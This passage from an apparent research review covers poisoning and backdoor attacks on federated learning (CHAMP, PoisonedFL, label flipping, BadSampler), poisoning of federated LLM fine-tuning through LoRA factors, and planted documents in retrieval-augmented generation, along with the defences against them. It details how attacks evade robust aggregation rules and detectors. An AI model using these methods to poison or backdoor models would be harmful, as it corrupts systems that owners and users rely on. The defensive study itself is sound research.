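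| Aggregation rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, cosine | CIFAR-10, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 99 | 1 | 89 | 2 | 83 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 96 | 1 | 79 | 4 | 82 |
| AlignIns | 0 | 98 | 2 | 27 | 2 | 34 |
| Robust learning rate | 30 | 100 | 26 | 97 | 27 | 75 |
| Median | 24 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
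| Trimmed mean | 28 | 26 | 23 | 22 | 37 | 27 |
| Geometric median | 100 | 98 | 43 | 43 | 46 | 45 |
| FoolsGold | 99 | 99 | 47 | 26 | 48 | 34 |

CHAMP raised the success rate by about 47 percentage points on average, and nearly all of the increase came against the first five rules. The median and the trimmed mean do not accept or reject whole updates, so the feedback is harder for the attacker to interpret. The geometric median and FoolsGold, which is weak against a lone attacker, already did little to stop the ordinary attack.

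Short updates probably explain much of the results against Krum. Euclidean camouflage shrinks the malicious update towards zero. In the earlier million-parameter example, honest updates have a length of about 10 and are about 14.1 apart, so an update close to zero is only about 10 from each of them. Krum would select it every time, and the shared model would move only where the attacker wants.

Cosine similarity did best against the last four rules, although it improved only slightly on the ordinary attack for the geometric median and FoolsGold. Against the first five, it brought almost no improvement. One likely reason is that it compares whole models, which point in nearly the same direction before and after local training. If training moves a model sideways by a tenth of its length, the cosine is still 0.995. The camouflage term is then only about 0.005, too small to affect training much.

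McGaughey and colleagues suggest Huber loss for an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule and so can't pick the best measure for it. On CIFAR-10, Huber loss raised the success rate by 38 points on average, compared with 43 points for the results they report as best. Some results look unstable. Against the robust learning rate, the attack with Huber loss succeeded on 75% of images with a 3×3 trigger but only 3% with a larger one.

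The experiments compare CHAMP only with an ordinary backdoor attack, so they do not show whether it beats other adaptive attacks. One client out of ten also leaves a clear trace in the shared model, but McGaughey and colleagues cite earlier work in which membership inference by a client became less effective as the number of clients grew.

### Pushes that add up

A shift of 0.1 per round adds up to 10 after 100 rounds if its sign never changes, but typically to only about 1 if the sign is random in each round. If the sign has a 10% chance of reversing each round, the typical total is about 2.9, and at 40% it is about 1.2. These totals ignore honest clients, who pull the model back as it drifts.

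*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how often existing attacks reverse direction between rounds. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack flipped the signs of about 10% of its update's coordinates per round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. In about the last 1,500 rounds, it flipped more than 40% per round, and the model recovered. The direction the attack opposes probably becomes mostly noise as training settles.

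Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for each parameter at the start and never changes it. The direction doesn't need to be chosen carefully, because a trained model fails if it moves far enough in almost any random direction. The attacker needs no data and does not know the rule. It only registers fake clients, for example by running phone emulators on a laptop. In round $t$, every fake client sends

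$$g'_k=\lambda_t\,v_k\,s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the fixed sign for parameter $k$, $v$ is a vector of length 1 that divides the push among the parameters, and $\lambda_t$ is the total length.

The attacker sets $v$ by subtracting its own previous update, rescaled to the length of the shared model's last change, from that change. The absolute values of the result roughly estimate how far genuine clients move each parameter.

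The length is $\lambda_t=c_t\,\|w_{t-1}-w_{t-2}\|$, so it scales with the size of the last change in the shared model. The factor $c_t$ starts at 8 and is adjusted using feedback. The attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of their fixed sign over the last 50 rounds. If the server had ignored the fake clients, each parameter would match its sign with probability 1/2. For a million parameters, we would then expect about 500,000 matches, and the chance of more than about 501,160 would be below 1%. If the count passes this 1% test, the attacker keeps $c_t$. Otherwise it multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

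This test can detect a very small influence because it requires a match in only 50.12% of parameters. The attacker cannot learn from it whether a different length would work better. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that on Purchase-100 only 32% of malicious updates passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME.

### PoisonedFL against eight defences

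Xie, Fang and Gong used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. They describe this as 20% fake clients, but the fake clients made up one sixth of the total. The server picked 10% of all clients in each round, and training lasted thousands of rounds.

The table gives error rates as percentages. The "best earlier" columns show the highest error caused by any of seven other attacks, five of which had access to every genuine client's update. Norm bound shortens long updates before averaging. FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote.

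| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best earlier | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase-100, no attack | Purchase-100, best earlier | Purchase-100, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 35 | 45 | 90 | 11 | 17 | 74 |
| Median | 34 | 61 | 90 | 17 | 50 | 71 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 68 | 90 | 8 | 70 | 54 |
| Norm bound | 35 | 90 | 90 | 8 | 26 | 71 |
| FLTrust | 35 | 47 | 89 | 21 | 65 | 67 |
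| FLAME | 38 | 43 | 80 | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| FLCert | 38 | 62 | 90 | 18 | 40 | 44 |
| FLDetector | 34 | 90 | 90 | 17 | 100 | 99 |

PoisonedFL reduced the CIFAR-10 model to guessing under most of the defences. It was weaker on Purchase-100, where FLAME limited the error to 28%. Even when there were only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, PoisonedFL still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

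FLTrust did much worse here than in its own paper. On Purchase-100, it gave malicious updates an average normalised trust score of 0.008 and genuine ones 0.007, so comparing updates with the server's reference did not separate the two groups.

The feedback mattered mainly against defences that reject whole updates. When Xie, Fang and Gong replaced the adjustable length with a very large fixed one, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bound, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector.

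An attacker could plausibly register hundreds of fake clients with a phone app that anyone can install. Xie, Fang and Gong acknowledge that this would be much harder in a group of banks or hospitals that verify one another.

A provider would also notice a model that does no better than random guessing. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use control theory to steer the model towards a chosen loss of accuracy, such as 10%.

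### Looking for the fixed direction

Xie, Fang and Gong also designed three defences against their own attack, PoisonedFL. The first counts how many signs in each client's update change from one round to the next. The server divides the clients into two groups by this count, removes the group with fewer changes, and trains again without it. PoisonedFL never changes a sign, so the server detects it easily.

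The attacker can respond by reversing a random share of the signs in each round and making the reversed values tiny. On CIFAR-10, reversing about 8% of the signs reduced detection to zero, and the attack still ruined the model. But this evades only a test that counts signs. If the other values stay about the same size, two successive updates from a fake client still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, which a server comparing whole updates could detect.

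The second defence looks for clients whose updates are unusually close to one another over 20 rounds. Attackers evaded it by adding random noise about 1.2 times as long as the original push, which reduces the cosine similarity between two fake clients' updates in one round to about 0.41. FoolsGold, which was not among the eight defences, compares clients' update histories. If the noise is new each time, the similarity between two fake clients' histories would be about 0.87 after each had taken part ten times.

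The third defence shortens the total change in the model since the start of training to a fixed length. This lowered the error, but the error remained high because the model had still moved in the attacker's random direction.

### What tracking clients can detect

A server that keeps a record of each client can look for changes in its behaviour. *STAR-FL* (2026) predicts each client's next update from a running average of its past ones, measures the cosine similarity between the prediction and the actual update, and flags the smaller cluster of clients as malicious. This suits the attack used in its experiments, where clients poison their data only every third round, but it assumes that honest clients behave more consistently than malicious ones. In PoisonedFL the malicious clients are the consistent ones, and FLDetector, which also looks for inconsistency, classified all of PoisonedFL's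 fake clients as honest.

If the server instead flagged clients that push the model in the same direction round after round, it would also flag honest clients with unusual data. Observing a client for more rounds gives a better estimate of that direction but doesn't show whether the client is malicious.

A small bias also takes many observations to detect. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, show that a test on one client needs at least

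$$K\ge\frac{(z_{1-a/2}+z_{1-b})^2\,\sigma^2}{\|\text{bias}\|^2}$$

observations, where $a$ is the rate of false alarms, $b$ is the rate of missed attackers, and each $z$ is the matching point on a normal distribution. With 5% false alarms and 20% missed attackers, a bias of $0.1\sigma$ requires about 785 observations. If a client takes part in 10% of rounds, this takes about 7,850 rounds. The server would also wrongly flag about 60 of 1,200 honest clients.

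Behfar and Mortier propose training several models on random groups of clients and looking for models that drift apart. In their simulations, this found poisoning earlier than FLANDERS, a filter that treats clients' successive models as a time series. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues describe FLANDERS in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. Under Behfar and Mortier's theorem, a shared bias $B$ in a fraction $p$ of clients adds $p(1-p)\|B\|^2$ to the variance that drives models apart. But attackers who send identical updates also remove their own share of the noise. In the million-parameter example, honest noise contributes a variance of 100. If 20% of clients send the same noise-free update with a bias of length 5, the total variance is $4+80=84$, so the models drift apart less than without an attack.

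Tracking also fails if attackers change identity. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tested client momentum with three clients that took turns being malicious. Each client's momentum then contained some of the attack, and training moved towards worse solutions than under a fixed attacker. Momentum can also help an attacker who keeps the same identity. Özfatura and Özfatura place their malicious shift at a right angle to the server's reference update. Because momentum makes that reference change slowly, the shifts stay aligned from round to round and add up.

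The server can also search for attackers after training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed during training because honest clients' data differed. The paper's method, FLForensics, starts from a misclassified input. It identified malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in the paper's experiments. The server must store checkpoints from training and can begin the search only after someone notices the misclassification.

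## Attackers who can change only their data

In PoisonedFL and most of the other attacks so far, the attacker writes its update directly. An attacker who can change only the training data has to find data that produces a harmful gradient, and for many harmful updates no such data exists. Newer attacks choose the data by optimisation and can do much more damage than simple label flipping, which usually did little harm to robust rules in early tests and made data poisoning look like a minor threat.

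Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, shows what the restriction means. An example with inputs $x$ and label $y$, which is 0 or 1, has the gradient

$$(p-y)\,x$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of class 1. Suppose that $p=0.9$ and the correct label is 1. The honest gradient is $-0.1x$, and flipping the label changes it to $0.9x$, which points the opposite way and is nine times as long. But the gradient still lies along $x$. To push the model in a different direction, the attacker needs different inputs, and to push harder it needs larger inputs or more examples.

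Neural networks restrict the attacker further. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. Their network has 1.6 million parameters, so an attacker would need about 520 images to control as many values. Even then, the attacker may be unable to produce some updates.

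### When data poisoning can match model poisoning

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that for some models the restriction makes no difference in the end. The proof covers personalised federated learning, in which each client $i$ keeps its own model $\theta_i$ and the server keeps a shared model $w$. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{Loss}_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\sum_i\|w-\theta_i\|^2$$

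The first sum fits each client's model to its own data. The second keeps the clients' models close to the shared one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each client sends the server the gradient of its term in the second sum, which is $2\lambda(w-\theta_i)$.

Suppose an attacker who can send any gradient is able to bring the shared model to a chosen target, and its gradients settle to a fixed value along the way. The theorem states that some dataset then brings the shared model as close to the same target as the attacker likes. The argument has two steps:

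1. Replace the attacker's gradients with a fixed fake model $\theta'$, chosen so that a client with this model would send the same final gradient.
2. Label a large dataset according to $\theta'$. Ordinary training on this dataset then produces a model close to $\theta'$.

For example, suppose there is one parameter and nine honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 0. The shared model is the average of the clients' models, so an attacker who wants it to be 1 needs its own model to be $\theta'=10$. The attacker can produce that model by training on enough data that fit a value of 10.

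The theorem requires a convex loss and a constant learning rate. It also requires that any client with enough honestly labelled data ends up with the model that generated its labels, whatever the other clients do. The paper proves this condition for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally fail it because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so the data cannot determine a unique set of parameters. The theory can still apply when clients retrain only the last layer of a network and keep the rest fixed, provided the attacker can create inputs that produce the internal representations it needs.

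Under these conditions, limits proved for model poisoning also apply to data poisoning, including the unavoidable error of $f/(n-f)$ in the earlier example with clients at 0 and 1.

The paper also turns the theorem into a practical attack. The attacker works out the sum of the other clients' gradients from the last change in the shared model, then sends whatever gradient would move the model to the attacker's target. Once these gradients settle, the attacker computes $\theta'$ and builds a dataset to match it. In the experiment, ten honest clients held 6,000 MNIST images each, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The attack succeeded with only 2,000 poisoned images. These images were efficient because they were close to the boundaries between classes, where each label carries the most information about $\theta'$.

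Many of these images had pixel values outside the valid range, which a server that checked the data could easily detect. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but required many more images. The server also used no robust rule. The gradient version of the attack failed when the server replaced the squared distance in the second sum with the plain distance, which limits any client's influence on the shared model. In the one-parameter example, this change replaces the average of the clients' models with their median, which stays at 0.

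### Turning a malicious gradient into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data poisoning can also ruin neural networks, which the equivalence theorem doesn't cover. They adapted gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research in which someone who sees a gradient reconstructs the images that produced it. Their attacker starts from a malicious gradient instead. At every training step, it does the following:

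1. Compute honest gradients on its own clean data.
2. Choose a malicious gradient $g^*$. In the most successful version this comes from Little Is Enough, with the size of the shift chosen to move the server's result as far as possible.
3. Adjust the pixels of $m$ poisoned images to minimise

$$\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla\text{Loss}(x_i,y_i)-g^*\Big\|^2$$

After each adjustment, the attacker sets any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. In the privacy setting, an exact solution must exist because real images produced the gradient. In poisoning, there may be no images that produce $g^*$ exactly, so the attacker may have to settle for a close match.

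The experiments used CIFAR-10 and added the poisoned images to each training batch. The server applied its aggregation rule to the gradients of individual images, so each image played the role of a client. The attacker knew the model's parameters and the server's rule but could not see the clean images in the batch.

Under plain averaging with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, poisoning 1% of images made training diverge in three of four runs. Multi-Krum, configured to tolerate 10%, also failed with 5% of images poisoned. It kept 91% of these poisoned images on average, but only about 0.02% of images designed to reverse the average gradient. Gradients of single images probably vary much more than those of whole clients, which would make the Little Is Enough attack harder to detect.

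But a high selection rate did not always cause serious damage, and Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that Multi-Krum still made training more robust overall.

The attack failed to stop the same network from learning with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The table compares an attacker who poisons images with one who sends the Little Is Enough gradient directly. Both accuracy columns show the best validation accuracy during training, in per cent, under plain averaging.

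| Share of poison | Direct gradient | Poisoned images | Epoch of best accuracy with poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 66.3 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 65.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 62.1 | 22 |

The poisoned images mainly slowed training, while the direct gradient reduced the model to guessing even at 1%. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the images' weaker effect to Adam's scaling, which prevents sudden divergence. But scaling did not stop the direct gradient, so the images' imperfect match to the malicious gradient must also matter. Adam is not a reliable defence against poisoned images. Those designed to reverse or stall training ruined a small vision transformer, a different type of network, though only at higher shares of poison.

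The attack also became weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real photographs. The attacker is unusually powerful for a data poisoner because it sees the current model and supplies new images at every step. Someone who uploads a dataset once, before training, could not do this.

### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker may be able to change only the labels, not the inputs, like a crowd worker who labels a company's images. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, looked for the most harmful labels such an attacker could choose.

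In each round, the attacker has write access to a share $a$ of the training examples and can flip the labels of at most a share $b$ of them, so it can change at most a share $ab$ of all labels. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, it can mislabel a tenth of all examples. It cannot change images or add new ones, but it sees the model and the honest gradient.

The attack aims to make the poisoned gradient point as far away from the honest one as possible. The derivation uses a linear classifier, which has a separate set of weights for each class. Let $\Delta_c$ be the honest gradient for the weights of class $c$. An honest training step would change the score of class $c$ on image $x$ by $-\eta\langle\Delta_c,x\rangle$. The attacker proceeds as follows:

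1. For each image it controls, find the class with the largest $\langle\Delta_c,x\rangle$. This is the class whose score honest training would lower most.
2. Subtract the value for the correct class. The difference is the gain from flipping the label.
3. Flip the labels with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out.

Suppose an image of class 1 has the values $-0.3$, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three classes. The best false label is class 3, with a gain of 0.5. A second image, of class 2, has the values 0.05, $-0.1$ and 0.04, so its best false label is class 1, with a gain of 0.15. An attacker who can flip only one label flips the label of the first image.

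El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for the attacker's goal in a single round if the server takes a plain mean. Making the best choice in each round may not be the best strategy over all of training.

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared the optimised attack with random flipping, using the same write access and flipping budget for both. The optimised attack generally reduced accuracy more, for both the linear classifier and a two-layer neural network. The extra damage therefore came from the choice of labels. Changing 5% of labels was enough to cause a measurable drop in accuracy.

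For the same number of flips, write access to more examples often helped the attacker more than being able to flip a larger share of the labels it could reach. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the attacker can flip 100 labels. With access to only 100 examples, it must flip all of them to use its budget, including those that gain it little or nothing, whereas with access to all 1,000 it can pick the 100 best. If the gains are normally distributed, the best tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

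### Why the flipped labels also harmed robust rules

The attack also damaged models trained with the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, although its derivation assumes a plain mean. Random flipping did less damage under both rules. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that the attack still works because the attackers' gradients come from real images and valid labels, and so remain close to the honest range. On average, the malicious clients' gradients were between 0.04% and 3% longer than the honest ones, so limiting gradient length alone would hardly affect them.

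In these tests, the damage approached that of Little Is Enough at the same nominal share of corruption. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The trimmed mean removed only the highest and lowest 10% of values, while the share of corruption went up to 45%, far more than that much trimming can withstand. The tests also used a fixed shift of three standard deviations for Little Is Enough. When attackers are few, the trimmed mean should remove most values that far out, so a smaller shift might have done more damage.

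The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the current model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this knowledge could train a substitute model on the data it controls, but they expect this to be less effective.

### Training on the hardest examples

In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), a malicious client trains mostly on examples that are hard to learn, leaving their inputs and labels unchanged. The attack exploits stochastic gradient descent's assumption that batches are random, because a federated server cannot check how a client picks them. This can keep the client's training error low while the shared model gets worse at classifying new data.

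The client uses a separate model to estimate how hard each example is. In the simpler version of the attack, the client collects the hardest examples in a pool a few times the size of a training batch, draws its batches from that pool, and updates the pool during training.

The other version learns which level of example difficulty does the most harm. A reinforcement-learning program uses the distribution of errors on training and validation examples to pick a target error $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The client then samples examples with errors near $\mu$ more often. The program improves its choices through a reward, which is the resulting increase in validation loss.

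In the main experiments, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected 10 clients in each round. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for a small network that reached 59.1% without an attack. BadSampler used the learned version.

| Defence | Label flipping | Fang attack | BadSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.2 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 58.9 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| Krum | 59.0 | 55.2 | 50.1 |
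| FLTrust | 59.0 | 56.7 | 50.1 |
| FoolsGold | 57.5 | 54.1 | 48.0 |
| FLDetector | 58.6 | 57.0 | 50.7 |

The robust rules roughly halved the damage compared with the plain mean, but accuracy still fell by at least eight points under each. The rules' tests barely distinguished malicious clients from honest ones. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine distance of 1.12 between honest clients and 0.89 between honest and malicious clients, so the malicious updates were on average closer to the honest ones than the honest ones were to each other.

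Some of the figures are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues use the same unattacked accuracy of 59.1% for every defence, although Krum usually lowers accuracy by several points even without an attack. Krum's accuracy under label flipping was almost exactly 59.1%, which is surprising for a rule that keeps only one client's update.

BadSampler also requires more access than the term "data poisoning" suggests. The attacker only has to read the data, but must replace the part of the training software that selects examples. Someone who controls only the data could perhaps get a similar effect by deleting the easy examples.

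### When the plain mean is safer

Robust rules are designed for attackers who can send anything. When attackers can change only labels, the plain mean can have a smaller error than leading robust rules if the honest clients' data differ enough from one another, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

Their attackers may change any share of their own labels but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly. The result depends mainly on two limits. One, $\xi$, is the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, so it measures heterogeneity. The other, $A$, is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average. With $f$ poisoned clients among $n$, the plain mean differs from the honest average by at most

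$$\frac fn\,A$$

$A$ is bounded if the attacker can change only labels, but not if it can write its update directly. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, flipping one label changes that example's gradient by a vector of length $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$, whichever false label the attacker chooses. Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is bounded for this model, assuming that the loss is smooth and that the noise in each client's gradient is bounded. For neural networks, they rely on experiments.

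A robust rule can make a larger error than the mean, as the earlier example of honest clients split between $-1$ and $+1$ shows. With five of each, the right answer is 0. If one poisoned client, whose labels limit it to the same range, also sends $+1$, the mean becomes about 0.09 and the median becomes 1.

Peng and colleagues show that when honest clients' data differ enough, the mean's error is of the lowest order any rule can achieve, whatever the share of poisoned clients. When the data are alike, robust rules lose little and can outperform the mean.

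The result also depends on the attacker being unable to change the inputs. In linear regression, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* shows that a single poisoned example can bring the shared model to any target if its input and label are large enough. The input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients, and the label in proportion to the square of that number. A server that relies on the plain mean therefore needs to ensure that clients train on inputs of normal size.

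### Checking the data instead of the update

Rules that compare updates do not directly test whether the data behind those updates are real. In some industries, real data must obey physical laws, and a server can check whether they do. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies water plants that jointly train a model to detect cyberattacks. The model learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new readings poorly. A malicious plant can add readings from an attack to its training data so that the model learns to treat that attack as normal.

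Updates are difficult to compare in this setting because honest plants differ in equipment and daily patterns of use. Nijsse and colleagues therefore check each client's data before its update reaches the aggregation rule. One check uses conservation of mass. If a tank with a cross-section of two square metres gains 0.01 cubic metres of water per second, its level must rise by 2.5 centimetres in five seconds. Another check is that a running pump moves water and a stopped one does not. The system learns these relations from clean records. An attacker who invents plausible readings for each sensor separately will usually violate them.

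To keep the readings private, the plant sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that its data pass the checks without revealing anything else about them. The tested version covers a sample of the records.

The checks accepted all 25 honest datasets from three test systems. On two of these systems, they rejected every set of invented readings that broke the relations between sensors. Four of the seven aggregation rules in the study accepted between 73% and 100% of invented data, and FoolsGold accepted all of the data from an attack that optimised its changes. The checks did nothing against attackers who wrote their updates directly, because the checks don't examine updates. A server that faces both kinds of attacker therefore needs to combine the checks with a defence against malicious updates.

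An adaptive attacker who knows the physical relations can adjust its poisoned readings to satisfy them all. But in tests with three malicious plants out of ten, this made the attack much weaker. Averaged over five aggregation rules, the checks prevented 78% of the loss in recall, the share of the targeted attacks that the model detects. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

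The checks can cover only what the plant measures. On one test system, nine relations detected 20 of 35 recorded attacks, so poisoned data based on the other 15 could pass without adjustment. A malicious plant can also submit a proof for honest data and then train on something else. Preventing this would require a proof of the training itself, which Nijsse and colleagues think would take too much computation.

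## Language models: shared fine-tuning and retrieved documents

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together often do not send a complete update. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside each large weight matrix. Only their product changes the model:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+AB$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so the client sends only 131,072 numbers. In a common design called FedIT, the server averages the clients' $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages.

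### Harmless factors, harmful product

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, honest clients send 1 for both, and the server accepts any value within 10% of 1. A client that raises both by 10% raises the product by 21%, because $1.1\times1.1=1.21$. A client that raises $A$ by 10% and lowers $B$ by 10% lowers the product by only 1%. Both clients pass separate checks on $A$ and $B$, because each number deviates by 10% in both cases.

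With full-size matrices, the effect also depends on how the two changes align. Checking $A$ and $B$ separately can also make honest clients look suspicious. If one client's $A$ and $B$ are the negatives of another's, the cosine similarity is $-1$ for each matrix, even though the products are identical.

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness, called Gradient Assembly Poisoning. The attacker first fine-tunes its own copy of the model to obtain a harmful pair of matrices. In each round, the clients it controls send matrices that pull the server's averages towards that pair. Each submitted matrix stays within a limited distance of the average and of the client's previous submission.

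They tested the attack on five models with ten clients, two of them malicious, using a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. The server took a plain average. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. The last two columns give the share of answers with openly malicious content.

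| Model | BLEU, clean | BLEU, attacked | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, attacked | Malicious, clean | Malicious, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 21.6 | 33.7 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 18.0 | 38.0 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 21.3 | 70.1 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% |

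The attack made malicious answers more common in every model, but they remained a small minority. The paper's headline increase of more than 800% is a rise in the share of malicious answers from 0.81% to 7.56% on one group of topics in LLaMA-7B. Its introduction reports that BLEU for LLaMA-13B fell from 0.83 to 0.71, which contradicts the results in the table.

Dong and colleagues then ran three detectors. A limit on distance from the average caught no malicious clients. FoolsGold caught 1.2% of them and wrongly flagged 2.1% of honest ones. Spectral signatures, which look for unusual directions of variation, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest clients. The attacker designed its matrices to satisfy distance limits but did not optimise them against the other two detectors.

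The distance limit of 2.5 standard deviations from the average was also a weak test. If the server calculates the average and standard deviation from all ten clients, two attackers who send the same matrix can never be more than two standard deviations from the average, however extreme the matrix is, because their own submissions inflate the standard deviation.

The experiments also do not show how much of the damage depends on the product of $A$ and $B$. The attack pulls them towards separate targets a little each round, and such small, repeated shifts can also ruin a model when clients send complete updates.

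### What checking the product would cost

Dong and colleagues suggest checking $AB$ as well, but did not test this against any attacker. They warn that it would make LoRA less efficient, but do not estimate by how much.

The cost can be small if the server only needs distances and angles. It can compare two clients' products without writing either of them out:

$$\langle A_1B_1,\,A_2B_2\rangle=\operatorname{tr}\!\big((A_1^{\top}A_2)(B_2B_1^{\top})\big)$$

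Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and both brackets are 16 by 16 in the example. One comparison takes about 2.1 million multiplications, while computing one client's product in full takes about 268 million. The server could therefore compare all ten clients with one another using fewer multiplications than it would need to compute one product.

However, checking each client's own product would not cover everything that enters the model. The server multiplies two averages, which gives

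$$\bar A\,\bar B=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_iB_j$$

With ten clients, this sum has 100 terms. Ten combine a client's $A$ with its own $B$, and the other 90 combine one client's $A$ with another's $B$. To control the result, a server has to examine these mixed terms too, or average the complete products instead.

### Imitating how parameters vary together

Even complete products can carry an attack if the attacker controls their distances and angles. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each update by its products and assumes that the attacker sees some of the honest ones. Its attack, AugMP, tries to reproduce relationships between parameters inside those updates.

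The attacker selects 500 or 1,000 parameters and lists the values that the visible honest clients sent for each one. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, which is high when two parameters rise and fall together across clients. These similarities are the links in a graph whose points are the parameters.

A neural network called a variational graph autoencoder learns to compress this graph and rebuild it. The attacker combines the rebuilt graph with the honest values to produce a first malicious update. It then adjusts that update to increase the shared model's error, using an augmented Lagrangian like AutoAdapt's to keep it within limits on its distance from the global update and its cosine similarity to honest updates. Cai and colleagues assume the attacker knows both limits.

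The graph is based on very little data. The experiments had five honest clients, so each list contained at most five numbers. Two unrelated lists of five random numbers typically have a cosine of about ±0.45, so many of the graph's apparent links could be due to chance.

Two more clients were malicious, and the server combined all seven updates in a weighted average. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, the attack reduced accuracy by about 10 points for DistilBERT, 26 for Pythia and 5.8 for Qwen2.5. These small language models have 67 million to 500 million parameters. On questions from Yahoo! Answers in ten categories, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.3% for DistilBERT, from 64.0% to 49.1% for Pythia and from 68.3% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5.

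The malicious updates' distances and cosine similarities overlapped with those of honest updates throughout training. Updates from the Little Is Enough attack stood out because they were too close to the global update and too similar to the others. When Cai and colleagues replaced the graph with a construction based on the honest average, the malicious updates were about 60% closer to the global update than honest ones, and the attack did less damage.

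This is indirect evidence of evasion. The attacker knew the limits, but Cai and colleagues did not run a detector or a robust aggregation rule. The experiments therefore do not show how many malicious updates a working defence would accept or how much harm those updates would do.

### Planted documents

An attacker can also mislead a language model without taking part in its training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can with a public encyclopedia, an attacker can plant documents that support a false answer.

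The retrieved documents correspond to clients' updates in federated learning. Planted documents have to match the same question and support the same false answer, so they tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this resemblance as a sign of an attack, as FoolsGold does with the similarity among sybils' updates.

The measurements cover three attacks, each tested on 100 questions from each of three datasets. In 896 of the 900 cases, the planted documents were closer to one another on average than to honest documents. In 862 cases, GuardRAG's clustering put all the retrieved planted documents into one group. None of the attacks tried to make its documents different from one another, so these figures describe attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

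### How GuardRAG chooses what to remove

GuardRAG works between the search and the answer:

1. Retrieve ten documents instead of the usual five, and remove near-copies.
2. Find the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. Sort these distances and look for the largest gap between consecutive values.
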